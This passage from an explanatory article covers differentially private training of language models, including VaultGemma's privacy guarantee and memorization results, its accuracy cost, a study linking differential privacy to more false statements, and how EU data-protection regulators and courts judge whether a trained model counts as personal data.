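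### Training with a guarantee from the start

Differential privacy works before the model has memorized anything, by limiting how much any single training example can change the model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) restates a basic theorem that later processing can't weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The theorem covers prompting, compression and fine-tuning on other text, all of which can undo unlearning.

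A company that fine-tunes a public model on its own records can apply differential privacy to fine-tuning alone. This protects the records but not the pretraining data, which the model may already have memorized. Protecting both requires differential privacy during pretraining as well.

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained this way. The model's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so including any one passage in the training data can make a given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from very rare exceptions.

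This guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a document. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. For seven copies, the simplest calculation gives an ε of 14 and raises the limit from 7.4 times to about 1.2 million times. The guarantee is similarly weak for a person whose phone number appears on many web pages. These are worst-case limits, so the actual leak may be much smaller.

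When the researchers ran the usual test for discoverable memorization on about a million training passages, VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even when completions could differ from the original text by up to 10%. All of the other Gemma models they tested reproduced some.

### What the guarantee costs

Google averaged each training step over about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise from obscuring what the model learned. The whole run processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, a lot for a model of this size. VaultGemma is still much less capable than a comparable model trained without differential privacy. The first three rows of the table come from Sinha and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote encyclopedia articles and software checked each statement.

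| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct statements about AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct statements about science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that VaultGemma is about five years behind models trained without differential privacy. On the science articles, it was no more accurate than GPT-2, a 2019 model released before those articles existed. Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in other ways, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between them. But Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same data as VaultGemma, also did much better than VaultGemma on both kinds of article.

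Ramesh and colleagues found a similar drawback to differential privacy in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on articles that included some about recent AI products. Without differential privacy, the share of correct statements about AI topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With an ε of 16 it rose to 33.8%, and with an ε of 8 it was 31.6%, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. Facts the model had learned in ordinary pretraining were largely unaffected.

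The cause is hard to avoid because the training method treats rare private facts and rare useful facts the same way. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts with an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those it was shown 900 times. The noise also spread probability over more possible words, so the model stated something false more often. A hospital could use differential privacy to hide its patients' details, but its model might also fail to learn about a rare disease and give wrong answers about it.

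### When a model counts as personal data

These results matter under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers personal data but not anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, the law doesn't apply to the model itself when its developer distributes it. If it isn't, people in the training data may have rights over it, such as the right to have their data erased.

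Regulators have disagreed about whether language models store personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they don't, because they contain only fragments of words and the relationships between them. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, instead required a case-by-case assessment in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, directly from the model or through queries. The assessment must consider every extraction method someone is reasonably likely to use.

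The Board tells regulators to look at how the developer chose the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including model inversion and reconstruction. Regulators should also consider who can use the model, since a public model faces more attackers than an internal one. The developer has to document all this. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use.

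VaultGemma's guarantee and its measured memorization would be strong evidence under this test, though repeated personal details would still need checking. A model fine-tuned on customer emails would be much harder to defend if an attacker could recover 40% of the masked addresses. The developer could reply that outsiders are unlikely to have redacted copies of the emails, but that argument would be weaker if the company had published such copies. The unlearning results suggest that a good score on a standard forgetting test isn't enough to show that a developer has erased someone's data.

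Later court rulings have not settled whether a model is personal data. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users, but the case was about whether the training was lawful. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on comments that a public authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data is not automatically personal data for every recipient; it depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. On that reasoning, a masked document might be anonymous to most readers but personal data to someone who can query a model trained on the original.
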